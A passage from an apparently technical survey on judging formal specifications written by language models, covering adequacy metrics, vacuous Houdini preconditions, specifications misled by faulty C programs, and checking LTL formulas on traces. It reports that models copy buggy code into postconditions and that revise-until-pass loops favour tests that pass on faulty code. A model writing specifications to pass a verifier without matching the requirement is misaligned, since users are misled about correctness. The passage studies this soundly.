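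Only 35.6% of the verified specifications were adequate, meaning that they accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. SpecGen, which uses a language model, produced verified specifications for 68% of the functions in one benchmark with its best setup, but adequate ones for only 44%. On a second benchmark, the rates were 37% and 11%. Houdini produced verified specifications for more functions than SpecGen, 94% on the first benchmark and 67% on the second, but adequate ones for only 2% on the first and none on the second.

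#### A precondition that excludes every input

Houdini starts with a large set of conditions built from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions instead of proving them, so it never refutes them, and contradictory preconditions accumulate.

For the letter-swapping function, the result could look like this:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| first precondition | c < 'A' |
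| second precondition | c > 'z' |
| postcondition | result = '7' |

The verifier has to show that the function returns '7' for every character that is both below 'A' and above 'z'. No such character exists, so the proof succeeds. The contradictory assumption about the shared lamp made every LTL rule pass for the same reason.

If a precondition excludes every valid input tested, the specification still has perfect post-correctness, because the postcondition applies only to inputs that the precondition admits. Its pre-correctness is zero, which reveals the problem. This was the case for 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition.

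The standard for adequacy uses only the two postcondition scores, so it can accept specifications with milder versions of this mistake. A precondition that excludes one of the five valid inputs can still leave post-correctness at 100% and post-completeness at 80%. When two doctoral students rated 100 specifications by hand, their judgement of adequacy matched the automatic one in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs.

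#### Using the scores as feedback

Misu and colleagues also let coding agents see the scores while writing specifications. On examples it had not seen, OpenAI's Codex raised its share of adequate specifications from 60% to 75% on the first benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a sample of the second. Claude Code's share also rose, but its verification rate fell from 86% to 74% on the first benchmark and from 68% to 45% on the sample, so a comparison by verification rate alone would have favored the version that wrote fewer adequate specifications. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls for each function.

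All these scores measure agreement with the existing code, because the outputs counted as correct come from running it. If a function contains a bug, a specification that describes the bug exactly gets a full score. The team had also replaced the function names, so the language models had little except the code to work from.

### When the program is wrong

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* studies this case using a benchmark of 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Three language models each wrote specifications from a problem's description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against each specification. A faulty program should fail this check if the specification matches the problem's description.

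| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct programs that passed | 73 (14.6%) | 126 (25.2%) | 78 (15.6%) |
| faulty programs that passed | 83 (9.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 69 (7.6%) |
| of these, specification misled | 48 (57.8%) | 27 (81.8%) | 36 (52.2%) |
| of these, specification weak | 35 (42.2%) | 6 (18.2%) | 33 (47.8%) |

A weak specification leaves out the condition that the program breaks. A misled specification follows the program's faulty behaviour instead of the description. Misled specifications account for more than half of the false acceptances for every language model.

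Faulty code misled GPT-5.5 in the fewest specifications. Its share is still high, at 81.8%, because it wrote very few weak specifications. Correct programs were about seven times as likely to pass as faulty ones with GPT-5.5, but less than twice as likely with GPT-5.4 mini. A pass with GPT-5.4 mini was therefore poor evidence that a program was correct.

Failures were not very informative either. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification the study classified as faithful. Many of the others contained syntax errors, stated a wrong rule or were too complex to classify.

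#### How the study separates weak from misled

The study runs each faulty program on up to 40 contest tests while a tool checks the specification. If a faulty program passed verification, its specification counts as weak when it accepts at least 60% of the runs that give a wrong answer and rejects at most 10% of the runs that give a right answer. Otherwise it counts as misled.

As described, this rule is flawed because even a specification that describes the bug exactly would accept every run and count as weak. Frama-C has already proved that the faulty program meets the specification, so the program's own runs should not violate it unless the precondition excludes the input.

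The study's manual review is better evidence. In a sample of 50 specifications from each language model, reviewers classified 48 as misled and 27 as weak, so the main finding still holds. A cleaner automatic test would check each specification against answers from a correct solution to the same problem. A specification that describes the bug should reject some of these answers, while one that is only weak should accept them.

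### How the bug gets into the specification

One problem in the study is to compute the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure of size *n*. The description defines each figure by adding a border of cells to the previous one, and a correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When it was also given the description, it defined the figure step by step, as the description does. This definition was closer to the requirement, but Frama-C could not prove that it agrees with the formula.

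Suppose the program leaves out the + 1. A copied postcondition would be result = 2n(n − 1), and it would pass just as easily. Copying the code is the easiest way to write a specification that verifies, whether or not the code is correct. Across the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 25.2% when it also saw the description, and 10.4% when it saw the description and the function's inputs and outputs but not its body.

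Language models have the same tendency when they write tests. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that the expected results in generated tests mostly described what the code did rather than what it should do. Meaningful names helped, probably because they reflect some of what the programmer intended.

The way tools select their output makes this worse. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, injected faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, so repairing the fault would make them fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The language model could revise each test up to six times to make it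 pass, and existing tools discard tests that still fail. Charoosaei and colleagues kept some of those failing tests, which were the only ones that could reveal a fault.

A loop that revises a specification until it passes the verifier creates the same pressure. The study of C programs tried a workflow that could stop after a failed proof if a second language model judged the specification faithful. This raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29.5%. With GPT-5.5, however, this share peaked after the first round of repair and then fell.

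#### Hiding the code

One remedy is to hide the function's body from the language model, as *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) does by giving it only the signature and documentation. In one case the programmer had forgotten to handle times after 12 o'clock, and GPT-5 could not copy the mistake because its prompt did not include the code.

Specifications written without the code are harder to verify when the program has loops, because proofs about loops need extra conditions that depend on the code. In the study of C programs, none of the specifications written without the function body passed the verifier for programs with nested loops. One compromise would be to write the precondition and postcondition from the description, freeze them, and then show the language model the code so that it can add the conditions that the proof needs.

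### Testing a specification on examples

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so tools should help users check it on concrete examples. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct input-output pair, and its completeness is the share of altered outputs it rejects. Both can be measured before any code exists. A bug in the program can affect the examples in Spec-Harness, but not examples that come from the user.

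Lahiri tried the method in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Reviewers had rated it strong, but it scored only 0.6 for completeness. When the right answer was [4, 5], it also accepted [4], because it didn't require the result to contain every shared element.

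The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset. It also found mistakes in the examples, such as one that gave 25 as the cube of 5. An incorrect example can make a good specification look wrong.

Lahiri cites two further results. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they approved or rejected a few tests selected by a tool called TiCoder. The tool chose inputs for which candidate programs produced different outputs. This is encouraging evidence for asking people about examples, but the developers were judging short programs, not formal specifications.

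Even on concrete examples, a proof can fail because the specification is wrong or because the model can't find the proof. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) required a language model to prove that a specification accepts each correct example. The best specification writer, Gemini 3 Pro, passed on 46 of 164 problems, but it passed on only 50 when given specifications written by experts. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

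### What carries over to LTL

For LTL, the examples are allowed and forbidden traces instead of correct and altered outputs. A short program can evaluate a formula on a trace exactly, so the result doesn't have the ambiguity of a failed proof.

Formulas need to be tested on both an allowed trace and a forbidden one, because a formula can pass one test and fail the other. In the search-and-rescue part of VLTL-Bench, English and colleagues found that the best system's formulas accepted the allowed trace 75% of the time and rejected the forbidden one 79% of the time, but did both only 54% of the time.

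Automatically altered examples carry over badly. Many functions have one correct output for each input, so any other output is wrong. An altered trace may still be allowed. These five runs are small changes to an ordinary session with the mail server, "login, data, logout":

| Altered run | The rule | ¬data W login |
|---|---|---|
| data, logout | rejects | rejects |
| login, logout, data | rejects | accepts |
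| login, data | accepts | accepts |
| login, logout | accepts | accepts |
| login, data, data, logout | accepts | accepts |

Somebody has to mark the last three of the five runs as allowed before the formulas are scored on how many wrong runs they reject. The correct rule then scores 2 out of 2, and ¬data W login scores 1 out of 2. If a program counted all five runs as wrong, the correct rule would score only 2 out of 5, while a formula that allowed only the original session would score 5 out of 5.

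As with TiCoder, a tool can choose which traces to ask about. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) finds traces on which candidate formulas disagree, but uses a language model rather than a person to judge them. One of its example sentences, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there," does not specify whether a robot may visit AP2 before AP1. A single labelled trace would settle the question. Ambiguities of this kind affected 31% of the sentences in two benchmarks.

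Saha and colleagues also formalised Virginia's driving laws. For each formula, they checked violating traces against the text of the law. The formulas for 89 of 106 laws passed. This check tests only soundness, because a formula that passes may still accept driving that the law forbids.

The length of the examples also matters, because finite traces cannot test a liveness property such as G(req → F ack) in ordinary LTL. Saha and colleagues use finite traces, whereas *Little Tricky Logic* uses infinite ones, with four ordinary states followed by a fifth that repeats forever.

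Pre-correctness also applies to assumptions, such as those about the owner of a vacuum cleaner. An assumption should admit every ordinary run. Pre-completeness has no close counterpart. A function's failure on an input shows that the input is invalid, but nothing in a protocol run shows that an assumption should have excluded that run.

Hiding the code from the language model should cause fewer problems for LTL properties than for program specifications. A model checker can search the state machine without extra conditions for loops, so the language model can write properties from the names and meanings of the propositions without seeing the transitions.

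The test with a correct program also applies to temporal formulas. On the mail server with the faulty logout, a language model that had studied the code might write G(O login → auth), which requires *auth* to stay true forever after the first login. This formula passes on the faulty server and fails on the correct one, which shows that the faulty code misled the model. The weak formula ¬data W login passes on both servers.
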